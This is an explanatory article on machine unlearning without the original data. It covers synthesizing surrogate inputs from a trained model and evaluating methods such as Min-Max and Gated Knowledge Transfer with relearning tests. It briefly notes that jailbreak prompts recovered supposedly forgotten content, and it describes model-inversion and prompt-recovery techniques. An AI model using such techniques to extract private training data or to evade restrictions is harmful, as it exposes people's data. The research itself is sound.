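# Removing capabilities from a trained model with synthesized inputs when the original data is unavailable

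## What does it mean to remove a capability without the original data?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove either a certain capability or the influence of certain training data. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who wanted systems that could forget chosen data along with everything computed from it. The first motive was privacy law. Researchers have since proposed using unlearning to remove copyrighted books, artistic styles, poisoned training data and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Most methods start from examples of what the model should forget. A smaller group instead synthesizes substitutes for those examples from the model itself.

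### One class out of ten

Suppose an image classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. These classes come from CIFAR-10, a common benchmark in research on this topic. Its training set has 50,000 photographs, 5,000 per class. The classifier gives each photograph ten probabilities, one per class, and training adjusts the network's weights until the correct class usually gets the highest probability. The owner then has to remove the classifier's ability to recognize trucks.

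The 5,000 truck photographs are the forget set, the data whose effect the owner wants to remove. The other 45,000 are the retain set, on which performance must not drop. One sure way to remove the ability to recognize trucks is to train a new classifier from scratch on the retain set alone. This new model is called the retrained reference, and it is the field's standard of comparison. It labels every truck as something else, most likely a car.

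Retraining costs about as much as training did, so unlearning methods look for a cheaper route to the same behaviour. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, write the aim this way. A training algorithm A turns the full dataset D into weights θ = A(D), and it turns the retain set D_r into weights θ_r = A(D_r). Unlearning should produce weights θ_u such that

M(x; θ_u) ≈ M(x; θ_r),

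where M is the network's output on an input x. They do not require θ_u to equal θ_r, since very different weights can behave almost identically.

Stricter definitions borrow from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so these definitions compare probability distributions over models. An unlearning procedure with output U satisfies the (ε, δ) version if, for every set R of possible models,

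Pr[A(D_r) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with U and A(D_r) exchanged. At ε = δ = 0 no test could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Methods that work without the original data have mostly come nowhere near this. When Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, surveyed the earlier ones, they found none with a formal guarantee. The case for those methods rests on experiments, so it matters a great deal what the experiments measure.

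### Three goals under one name

Suppose a photographer asks the classifier's owner to delete her forty truck photographs and their effect on the model. A model retrained without them still recognises trucks, because 4,960 other truck photographs remain. It probably still labels her forty correctly too. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that deleting the influence of particular records need not lower accuracy on those records. Deletion should remove only the extra knowledge the model gained from training on those forty.

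An example's memorization score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. An ordinary photograph of a truck scores near zero. A photograph of a cat that somebody labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would guess that label without training on it. If all forty photographs score near zero, the right way to delete their influence is to leave the classifier as it is. The evidence that deletion worked is how closely the classifier matches the retrained reference. A common check is a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a given example was in the training set.

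Another owner may only want the product never to answer "truck". One line of code that blocks the tenth output is enough, and it reduces accuracy on trucks to zero without changing any weights. Language models have similar measures, such as output filters and trained refusals, which are enough for many products. The owner needs evidence that the behaviour does not return when people try to elicit it. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites work in which paraphrases, questions in other languages and jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get around a model's restrictions) often recovered supposedly forgotten content.

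Removing data from a model doesn't guarantee that it will stop producing a particular output, or vice versa. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone number. A developer can delete the number from the training data and retrain, but the new model may still produce it because it learned from other data what phone numbers look like. A filter can also block the number while the weights still encode it.

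The most demanding goal is to make a removed capability, such as recognizing trucks, about as hard to restore as it would be to teach to a model that never had it. A score of zero on trucks is weak evidence that a method has achieved this. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, note that some methods move the decision boundaries in the last layer but leave the forgotten class recoverable from the network's representation, the pattern of internal activations that an input produces.

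Two kinds of evidence help show whether a capability has been removed. The first is performance on held-out tasks that do not reuse the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another company's mathematical reasoning traces. If the model refuses the questions in that dataset but still solves new problems because of the traces, it still has the capability. The second is a relearning test, which gives the unlearned model a small further update and measures how fast the capability comes back.

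Relearning speed is only meaningful in comparison, because a network that already recognizes cars and ships will learn trucks quickly even if it was never trained on them. Chundawat and colleagues therefore proposed an index that divides the relearning time of the unlearned model by that of the retrained reference. A value near one is ideal, while a value far below one means the unlearned model retained some information about the class.

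In the ten-class example, the goals partly overlap. When the forget set holds every truck, deleting the influence of those records and removing the behaviour have the same target, as Triantafillou and colleagues observe. That makes class removal a convenient test, but methods look somewhat better on it than they would on less separable capabilities. A general skill such as edge detection is learned from the whole training set, so there is no natural subset to leave out, and "the model retrained without it" has no clear meaning. Where retraining is meaningful but takes too much compute, Yoon and colleagues want researchers to state openly what they use as a substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the disputed data was added.

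Evidence that one goal was met can also mislead about another. If a membership attack fails on the photographer's forty trucks, that is a good result for her, but the classifier may still recognise every other truck. The result is useless to somebody who wanted the classifier to stop recognising trucks.

The two 2026 papers on terminology propose conflicting narrow definitions of "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept. In common usage, "unlearning" covers both, as well as output suppression.

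### Why the data is missing

The original data is often unavailable because of deletion law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data "without undue delay". Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, argue that a provider must therefore delete the records from storage before it starts to unlearn, since an unlearning run would cache or copy data that the provider is no longer allowed to keep. The provider would then have no forget set to use. Bogen and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers often assume Article 17 applies to trained models, but that lawyers and regulators have not settled the question.

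Data can also become unavailable because of contracts or cost. Chundawat and colleagues point out that some companies rent out datasets for a limited time or charge for each access, and that a public dataset can disappear. Keeping a copy of everything is expensive. If the data is gone when a valid deletion request arrives, the owner may have to scrap the model. In federated learning, many users train a shared model and send only weight updates to a central server, so the server never has the data. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) add in *Jellyfish* that it may be unacceptable to ask users to upload faces or medical records, even so that the model can forget them.

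Open-weight models are another case, because the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training corpus. Researchers who work on these models do not know which training examples produced a given behaviour, and Triantafillou and colleagues remark that the forget sets in use may never have been part of the training data. Methods that guarantee exact removal do not help, because they require a special training procedure from the start. Bogen and colleagues give Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight language model, as an example of a model that nobody can adapt to these methods after training.

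Finally, some material is too harmful to share. Child sexual abuse images have turned up in training data, and nobody can distribute them as a forget set. Dangerous technical knowledge poses a similar problem, because a forget set thorough enough for unlearning would also teach that knowledge to anyone who read it.

### What "zero-shot" can mean

Cases differ in how much data is missing, and the terminology is inconsistent. Chundawat and colleagues introduced "zero-shot" unlearning for the extreme case, in which the method gets the trained weights and the name of the class to forget, but neither the forget set nor the retain set. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call the same situation "data-free" in *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* and also rule out similar data from elsewhere. This is source-free unlearning in the strict sense, where only the model is available.

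Not having the original data restricts what anyone can ask a model to forget. A request to forget "truck" is workable because the classifier has an output for trucks, but a request to forget "the forty photographs by this photographer" is not, because nothing identifies those photographs without the photographs themselves. Ahmed and colleagues count this as a major limitation of Chundawat's methods, which can forget only whole classes.

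Other researchers, including Foster (2024) in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, use "zero-shot" when the forget set is available and only the retain set is missing. Ahmed and colleagues also work in this setting but prefer the term "source-free". They describe Chundawat's methods as needing the forget set, which Chundawat and colleagues expressly exclude. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use the clearest name, "forget-only", in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, and prove that no method in this setting can match retraining for every learner. The practical risk here is damage to the other nine classes, so any stand-ins replace the retain set. Chen and colleagues make theirs by altering each forget sample slightly until the classifier assigns it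 to another class.

"Zero-glance" describes the reverse situation, in which the owner has access to retained data but may not look at the forget set. The term comes from UNSIR, a method developed with face recognition in mind, where the system should forget a person without using any picture of them. Song and colleagues study a stricter setting, "few-shot zero-glance", which uses only 5% of the original data, none of it from the forgotten class.

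A few cases fit none of these. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one sample of each person to be forgotten plus the retained data, and note that their "data-absent" method is not data-free. The "zero-shot" variant in *Representation Unlearning* (2026) uses no retained samples but requires the sizes of the training and forget sets.

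The labels affect how to read the results. For instance, Chen and colleagues compare their method, which uses real forget samples, with one of Chundawat's, which uses no real data. A better score in that comparison may be partly due to the data, not just the algorithm.

### The update and the test use different inputs

A gradient-based method runs an input through the network, measures an error on the output, and shifts the weights in the direction that changes that error. Without truck photographs, a source-free method has to synthesize surrogate inputs to stand in for the missing data. It might start from random pixels and adjust them until the classifier labels them "truck" with high confidence. The result need not look like a truck, and it can look like coloured noise. A photograph of a truck is a natural input for this classifier because it is the kind of input used in training or expected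 in use, whereas the noise is an unnatural input.

Song and colleagues' formulas show the gap plainly. Their method chooses new weights by minimising

−λ · L(synthetic inputs) + (1 − λ) · L(retained samples),

where L is the classification loss, a measure of error, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. Minimising the first term drives up the error on synthetic inputs that carry the label of the forgotten class. Their criterion for success, however, is that the loss on the real forget set should be much higher after the update than before it. No real example of the forgotten class enters the update, and the criterion concerns nothing else. They do not even try to imitate the missing photographs; their synthetic samples deliberately depart from the true distribution.

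The central question about this approach is whether an update computed on surrogate inputs also changes how the model responds to natural ones and, if so, whether it removes the capability or only suppresses the output. The update might alter only the response to noise, or it might stop the classifier from answering "truck" to real trucks while the representation still separates them from cars.

In a laboratory, researchers can measure whether a capability has been removed because they keep real photographs aside for testing. Ahmed and colleagues concede that verification is harder for an owner who lacks the original data. The owner can take new pictures of trucks, but cannot replace a particular patient's scans or text that nobody should possess.

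*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) gives some theoretical reason for caution. It treats a milder case, in which a substitute dataset replaces the original. To keep its guarantee, the method must add more random noise to the weights as the total variation distance between the two distributions grows. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it is hard to estimate without the original data. For surrogate inputs that look like static, it would be close to 1. If unlearning on such inputs works, it is probably not because they resemble the missing data.

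## How are surrogate inputs made from a trained model?

Gradients can be used to adjust a network's input as well as its weights. An owner who has only the weights of the ten-class classifier can hold them fixed, start from random pixels and compute how a small change in each pixel would change the output. Many methods for making surrogate truck images start from this calculation and differ mostly in what they add to it.

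### Optimizing pixels

Let f be the classifier, y the chosen class and L the classification loss. The simplest surrogate input is

x* = argmin_x L(f(x), y).

The optimizer repeatedly updates the input x with the step x ← x − η·∇_x L(f(x), y), where f is the classifier, L is the loss, y is the target class "truck", and η is a small step size. It stops when the classifier gives "truck" nearly all the probability. Interpretability researchers call this feature visualization, and often target an internal unit instead of a class. Privacy researchers, who worry that somebody could recover training data this way, consider it a form of model inversion.

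The resulting input usually looks like coloured noise. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, but the objective constrains only ten outputs. An enormous number of inputs therefore satisfy it, and hardly any are photographs. *CovarNav*, by Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. The classifier was trained on photographs, so its outputs on noise are more or less arbitrary.

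The network's architecture adds to the noise. Many image networks shrink the image as it passes through, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that each such layer puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, which the optimizer then copies into the image. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation for the noise, but they do not fully understand it. They also got better-looking images by maximizing the raw score for a class (the logit) than by maximizing its probability, since the probability of "truck" can rise simply because the scores of the other nine classes fall. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear too, though the noise still dominates.

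Plain descent also tends to produce one extreme example per starting point. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Source-free Unlearning via Energy-Guided Data Synthesis and Discrimination-Aware Multitask Optimization*, use Langevin dynamics instead, which in its basic form repeats

x ← x − (η/2)·∇E(x) + √η·ε.

Here E is an energy function that is low for inputs treated as likely, and ε is fresh random noise at every step. The noise keeps the samples spread over the whole low-energy region, whereas plain descent would settle at the bottom. Because sampling this way normally takes many steps, the method adds momentum and a Runge–Kutta scheme, a standard numerical technique for following a curve accurately with larger steps.

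### Adding a prior

To get something closer to a photograph, the objective needs a second term that penalizes unnatural images:

x* = argmin_x L(f(x), y) + R(x).

The mildest versions of R encode general assumptions about pictures. Total variation, for example, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so penalizing it smooths out noise, but also real edges. Another technique is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up.

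*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) found a much stronger prior in statistics stored in the model file. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalization layers. During training, such a layer computes the mean and variance of each channel of activations over the current batch of images and uses them to rescale the activations. It also stores running averages of both, which the network needs later to classify images one at a time. These averages come with the weights and summarize the training photographs at every depth of the network.

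DeepInversion, the method built on this, looks for a batch of synthetic images x̂ that minimizes

L(f(x̂), y) + α_tv·R_TV(x̂) + α_ℓ2·R_ℓ2(x̂) + α_f·Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x̂) − m_l‖₂ + ‖σ²_l(x̂) − v_l‖₂ ).

The loss L is low when the classifier assigns each image to its chosen class. R_TV is total variation, and R_ℓ2 penalizes large pixel values. The sum over the network's layers pushes the synthetic batch to produce activations with the same mean and variance as the real photographs did. In layer l, μ_l(x̂) and σ²_l(x̂) are the mean and variance for the synthetic batch, while m_l and v_l are the stored running averages of these statistics for the real photographs. The weights α set the balance between the terms.

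For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues synthesized 256 images at a time, with 2,000 updates per batch. Larger images took far more computation. Synthesizing 215,000 of them from a network trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) took 2,800 GPU-hours. Starting at half the resolution reduced the GPU-hours roughly tenfold.

DeepInversion images are recognizable, often with a fitting background, such as water around a catamaran. They also depend less on the quirks of a single network than images made with the pixel penalties alone. Yin and colleagues made both kinds with one ImageNet classifier, which labelled all of them correctly, and then tested them on other classifiers. One of these, VGG-11, correctly labelled 80.1% of the DeepInversion images but only 6.7% of the others. The DeepInversion images are somewhat alike in colour and background, perhaps because a classifier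 keeps little information beyond what it needs to tell classes apart.

The stored statistics m_l and v_l pool all ten classes, which limits their use for forgetting a single class such as trucks. Matching them would pull a batch of only synthetic trucks towards the average of the whole dataset. The statistics are better suited to synthesizing a stand-in for the retain set, which is how Abbasi and colleagues use the DeepInversion loss. They have the real forget set and synthesize the rest.

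The trick also works only with batch normalization, as Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models, usually have layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each input and stores none. Weak priors work badly on such networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) optimized images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, using a method that favours coarse patterns. The images still had far more fine-grained detail than photographs do. They did not see this excess with older networks.

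Their remedy, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over real photographs and optimizes only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. This needs no stored statistics from the classifier. It does need one average computed from natural images, which Fel and colleagues took from ImageNet.

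### Searching a ready-made generator

A pre-trained image generator G turns a short random vector z, its latent input, into a realistic picture. The search can then run over z instead of over pixels:

z* = argmin_z L(f(G(z)), y) + λ·R(z).

The optimizer passes the gradient back through the classifier and then through the generator. The realism term R keeps the search among vectors for which the generator works well. It might penalize vectors unlike those the generator was trained on, or use the score of a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. The surrogate input, G(z*), usually looks like a photograph.

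The realism comes from the generator's training data. If the classifier recognizes trucks only by their wheels, the generator will still add a cab, a cargo bed and a road, because it learned from complete photographs. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's, and they left such methods out of their comparison because a learned prior guarantees good realism scores. For unlearning, realistic images are an advantage, since the update should affect natural inputs. But a generator that can produce the forgotten class must have learned it, or something very similar, from examples. If the forget set is unavailable for legal or safety reasons, such a generator may be unavailable too.

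### Training a generator on disagreement

A generator can also start from random weights and learn without any photographs. The method needs two classifiers: the original model as teacher T, which stays fixed, and a student S that learns to copy it. They play a game:

min_S max_G E_z [ D( T(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ],

where E_z is the average over random vectors z and D measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are. In each round the generator makes a batch of images and updates itself to increase the disagreement. The student then trains on generated images to reduce it. As the student learns one region of the input space, the generator moves to another that the student still gets wrong.

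Yin and colleagues add the same idea to pixel optimization through an extra penalty, 1 − JS(p_T, p_S), where p_T and p_S are the outputs of teacher and student. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The penalty favours images that the teacher classifies easily and the student does not. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they synthesized a new batch after every 50 training steps of the student.

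The basic game does not reward natural-looking images. Yin and colleagues call the images from DAFL, an earlier method that trains a generator against a fixed teacher, "unrecognizable". But a trained generator makes a new batch in a single pass, while pixel optimization needs thousands of updates.

Forgetting also causes a problem for the game. If the student never learns trucks, the disagreement on trucks never shrinks, so the generator is still rewarded for making them. Zhang and colleagues printed samples that seem to fit this. They tested several methods for forgetting the digit 1 in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With the method of Chundawat and colleagues, the generator still produced many 1s. A modification that inhibits the forgotten class left far fewer. Zhang and colleagues also blame the poor training of Chundawat's student, which made it a weak opponent for the generator.

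A little real data can make a generator more precise. Song and colleagues train theirs on a small part of the retained data. Yoon, Nam and colleagues assume a few examples of what the model should forget. Their main case is a digit classifier whose training set contained hundreds of crossed sevens mislabelled as twos, of which the owner has only a handful. They give the generator an extra class for images like these, so a few real examples can specify a group smaller than one of the classifier's classes. A loss pulls the average internal activations of the extra class towards those of the real examples, but ignores the variances, which a handful of images would estimate badly. Other losses encourage low total variation, matching batch-normalization statistics, and classifier outputs that stay the same when the image is flipped, rotated or cropped. A filter then discards images that the classifier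 labels uncertainly or inconsistently.

### Skipping the image

Most classifiers end in a simple layer called the head. A feature extractor e turns the image into a vector, its embedding, and the head h turns the embedding s into ten scores, h(s) = W·s + b. Dehghani Tafti, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) argue in *A Universal Source-Free Class Unlearning Framework via Synthetic Embeddings* that synthesizing images takes a lot of computation and is unnecessary for class unlearning. They draw random vectors in the classifier's intermediate space and use the model to label them. The vectors labelled "truck" replace the forget set, and the others replace the retain set. An existing unlearning method then runs on these vectors, so no inputs have to be optimized.

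Sampled embeddings can be vectors that no image, not even noise, could produce. Dehghani and colleagues, who sample embeddings the same way in their relearning audit, draw them from a standard normal distribution and note that they generally lie away from real features. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, an embedding has 512 entries, none of them negative. A random normal vector of that length has about 256 negative entries. The chance that it has none is 2⁻⁵¹², or roughly 1 in 10¹⁵⁴, so practically no sampled vector could come from an image.

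A synthetic embedding enters the network after the feature extractor, so a loss computed on it has no gradient with respect to the extractor's weights. An update that uses only synthetic embeddings can therefore change the head but not the features the head receives.

*DISCERN* (2026) combines real images to be forgotten with synthetic embeddings for the retained classes. The images pass through the whole model, while the embeddings go straight to the classifier. Each class's embeddings are sampled from a distribution fitted to the original model's features. They should resemble real features much more closely than random vectors do, but the distributions have to be fitted while the data is still available.

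### Text

Pixel optimization does not carry over directly to language models. It relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly redder, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, and no token equals "truck" plus a small step along the gradient. Trying every combination is infeasible because Llama 2, an open-weight language model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts.

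The model converts each token to a vector, which an optimizer can adjust freely, but the optimized vectors fall between those of real tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that replacing each vector with the nearest token can lose much of the optimization's effect. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification* (2020) uses the optimized vectors without converting them to text, but reports that a gap between synthetic and real sentences remains. Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice of a token with a smooth mixture of tokens, had moderate success on small models and failed on the larger BERT.

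A more reliable method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, swaps whole tokens. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this vector estimates how the objective would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed in that position. The estimate is rough because swapping a token is a large change, so the method uses it only to shortlist candidate swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of these candidates and keeps the best prompt.

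This search easily gets stuck in local optima. Thompson and colleagues ran their extension of it sixty times on one neuron, and the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) does better by first growing many prompts in parallel from tokens the model assigns high probability, then swapping tokens.

Without a prior, the prompts come out as gibberish, the textual counterpart of noise images. Thompson and colleagues therefore maximize

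f(t) − (λ/n)·Σ_i H_i,

where f(t) is the target's response to a prompt t of n tokens, and H_i measures how improbable a language model finds the i-th token. In one test they looked for prompts after which the model's next word would be "dog", without using the word itself. A fairly fluent solution was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a perplexity (a measure of improbability) of 91. The strongest solution had a perplexity of 18,840 and contained scraps of code.

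Another approach trains a second model to recover prompts from the first model's output. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, ran about 2.3 million prompts through Llama 2 and recorded the probability it gave each of its 32,000 tokens of coming next. They cut each list of log-probabilities into 42 pieces, each sized to fit the input of another language model, T5, and trained T5 to write out the original prompt. It recovered about a quarter of unseen prompts exactly. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the probabilities from several successive steps. *PTP* (2026) describes a model that reads the response in reverse and predicts the prompt's tokens from last to first.

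These decoders recover a prompt that someone has just given the model, and Morris and colleagues say they are not trying to recover training data. To get surrogates for a forget set, the owner still needs inputs to feed the model. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates surrogates for personal details such as addresses. Its method takes sentence templates from the personal data that trained the target model, fills them with random names and numbers from a public pool, runs the results through the model and decodes the output probabilities into new text. A language model then marks the sensitive words. The method is only partly data-free. It doesn't use the private entries, but the sentences around them come from the private dataset, and the decoder was trained on real text.

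The easiest option is to prompt the model to generate the inputs. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) has the target model write its own forget set, so that the examples match the knowledge in that model. To remove a whole domain, the method starts from seed terms and then probes the model for implicit or high-risk knowledge. To remove particular statements, it has the model rephrase them in many ways. Generation stops when new text adds little variety.

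A text classifier cannot generate text, so *Prompting to Distill* (2022) uses a separate language model to write the inputs, which brings in outside data just as an image generator does. The paper's samples are fluent but odd. One, meant to describe a company, is about two men "who are married in Iowa" and visit a car factory. The classifier assigned it to the company class with 94% confidence.

Surrogates that look natural mostly depend on outside knowledge. DeepInversion and self-written text come closest to being exceptions.

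| Technique | What it assumes | What the outputs look like | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel optimization | Weights and a class label | Coloured noise with traces of the object | None |
| DeepInversion | Batch-normalization layers | Recognizable images, similar in colour and background | General beliefs about smooth images |
| MACO | Gradients through the network | Images with natural levels of fine detail | Average spectrum of real photographs |
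| Pre-trained generator | A generator that covers the class | Realistic photographs | Everything the generator learned from its own data |
| Generator trained on disagreement | A student to train alongside | Often unrecognizable | None in the basic form; some versions use a few real samples |
| Random embeddings | Access to the layers after the feature extractor | Vectors that no image would produce | None; *DISCERN* needs distributions fitted to real features |
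| Token search | Gradients and many model runs | Gibberish, or roughly fluent text with a penalty | A language model to judge fluency, possibly the target itself |
| Text decoder | Output probabilities and something to feed in | Readable text | Real text for training; for Zhou and colleagues, private templates too |
| Prompting | A model that can write about the topic | Fluent text, sometimes odd | The topic and seed terms; for classifiers, a separate language model |

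## How do the methods make a classifier forget, and how well do they score?

An owner who has synthetic stand-ins for the missing photographs can use them in two ways. In-place unlearning trains the existing classifier further until it stops recognizing trucks. Filtered distillation trains a new classifier to copy the existing one on everything except trucks. Chundawat and colleagues introduced one method of each kind for the case with no real data. Their in-place method, Min-Max, did so badly that they treat it as a baseline. Their distillation method, Gated Knowledge Transfer (GKT), is the one later researchers have tried to beat.

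### Overwriting a class with noise

Min-Max optimizes a batch of 256 noise images for each class, in 400 steps. For the nine retained classes, the noise minimizes the classification loss, so the classifier assigns it confidently to the chosen class. For trucks, the optimizer instead minimizes

−L(M(N), truck) + λ‖N‖²,

where N is the noise, M is the classifier, L is the classification loss, and the last term keeps the pixel values small. The result is an image that the classifier considers as unlike a truck as possible.

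The method then labels each noise image with its class and trains the classifier on all of them in the ordinary way, for one to three rounds. The classifier learns to label noise that looks nothing like a truck as "truck", which should overwrite what it had learned about real trucks. The idea comes from UNSIR, which uses the same kind of noise for the forgotten class but real photographs for the others.

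Chundawat and colleagues tested this by removing the airplane class of CIFAR-10 from AllCNN, a small network made only of convolutional layers. Accuracy on airplanes fell from 87.49% to 5.11%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 84.05% to 20.48%. Random guessing among those nine would score about 11%.

With LeNet, an older and smaller network, the noise sometimes barely lowered accuracy on the class to be forgotten. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy on zeros fell from 99.59% to 99.37%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, LeNet's accuracy on the digit to be forgotten rose from 81.42% to 89.73%. The network had apparently learned to classify the noise as a zero and still recognized real zeros as before.

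Min-Max pushed forget accuracy below 20% in four of the nine single-class tests, but in all four, retain accuracy also dropped to about 20% or less. It came closest to selective forgetting with LeNet on CIFAR-10, where forget accuracy fell from 65.25% to 23.98% and retain accuracy only from 59.80% to 55.32%.

The noise standing in for the retained classes probably worked less well than the noise for the forgotten class. When Song and colleagues ran UNSIR on CIFAR-10 with just 5% of the real retained photographs, forget accuracy fell to 0%, while retain accuracy fell only from 90.23% to 84.00%. They used a different network, ResNet-18, so the comparison is rough.

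### Copying everything except one class

GKT starts with a student that has the teacher's architecture and random weights. A generator makes images on which the two disagree, and a filter sits between the generator and the student. An image x passes only if

T_f(x) < 0.01,

where T_f is the probability that the teacher gives to the forgotten class. A ten-class network that knows nothing gives each class about 0.1, so the filter admits only images that the teacher considers quite unlike a truck. On these the student minimizes

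D_KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + β·L_at,

where the first term is the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. The second, with β = 250, compares where in the image the two networks are most active at several layers. The generator takes one training step for every ten of the student's.

In principle nothing has to be erased, because the student never learned to recognize trucks. GKT is therefore closer to retraining than to editing, but it uses a teacher and synthetic images instead of labelled photographs.

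The filter's threshold has to be well below 0.1. At 0.5, the filter failed to keep the forgotten class out. At 0.1, the generator eventually produced no inputs that passed the filter, and the student stopped learning around epoch 1,750. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both worked, and 0.01 was faster.

The results were good on AllCNN. After forgetting airplanes, the student scored 81.97% on the retained classes of CIFAR-10 and 0% on airplanes. Accuracy on the retained classes was 92.43% on SVHN and 97.12% on MNIST, both within about two points of the original model's. Accuracy on these classes dropped more with other networks. With ResNet9, a small residual network, it fell from 84.83% to 56.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.76% to 39.44% on SVHN. With LeNet, it fell from 59.80% to 41.32% on CIFAR-10.

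The loss in retain accuracy also depends on which class is removed. Chundawat and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from AllCNN and compared the student with the retrained reference. The student's retain accuracy was lower by 0.09 points when deer were removed, 1.95 for trucks, 10.53 for cats and 10.63 for dogs. Removing cats makes the task easier for a retrained model, since it can no longer mistake dogs for cats, and the retrained reference reached 88.16%, while the student reached 77.63%. The student probably scored lower because a filter strict enough to reject any sign of a cat also rejects many synthetic dogs.

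### How the zeros came about

GKT scored 0% on the forgotten class in every test that Chundawat and colleagues reported. But they used real images to choose which checkpoint of the student to report. Of the checkpoints that scored 0% on the forgotten class, they took the one with the highest accuracy on the retained classes. Because a checkpoint had to score 0% to be reported, the informative number is the accuracy on the retained classes.

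The choice of checkpoint matters because forget accuracy can rise again if training continues. It rose sharply around epoch 250 with AllCNN on MNIST. By then the generator is mostly making images of the forgotten class, and those that fall below the threshold start to carry information about that class. With LeNet, forget accuracy stayed at zero throughout.

A model owner without the original data cannot use this method to decide when to stop. Chundawat and colleagues propose generating test images with DeepInversion instead, and they tried this with AllCNN on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Accuracy on the synthetic forgotten class rose sharply at nearly the same epoch as accuracy on the real one, and the synthetic and real accuracy curves for the retained classes were almost identical. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one architecture and one class per dataset, and they still used real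 data to choose when to stop for their main results.

Their robustness check has a different weakness. They attacked the MNIST student with model inversion, optimizing a blank image until the network classified it as a zero. The original model produced roughly circular patterns in some of twelve attempts, while the student and the retrained reference produced only random ones. The attack tests how the student responds to optimized inputs, and the student was trained entirely on synthetic inputs chosen to keep zeros out. It could therefore fail even if the student's internal activations still separated real handwritten zeros from other digits.

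Chundawat and colleagues also tried a membership inference attack, which labelled everything as training data, including test images the model had never seen. They conclude that the attack is too unreliable to detect a leak. Its results are not evidence of successful forgetting either.

### The Anamnesis Index

A relearning test is a better check. The relearning index of Chundawat and colleagues, which they call the Anamnesis Index (AIN), is

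AIN = rt(M_u, M_orig, α) / rt(M_s, M_orig, α).

Here rt is the relearning time, the number of small batches of training data a model needs before its accuracy on the forgotten class comes within a margin α of the original model's. M_orig is the original model, M_u is the unlearned model and M_s is the retrained reference. The margin was 5%. Without it, some unlearned models would have looked more thoroughly unlearned than they were, because they regained most of their accuracy within a few steps but took very long to regain all of it.

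For AllCNN on CIFAR-10, the index (ideally one) was 0.11 after Min-Max and 0.81 after GKT. On SVHN, it was only 0.37 after GKT. Although the student had scored 0% on the forgotten digit, it relearned that digit in about a third of the time the retrained reference took.

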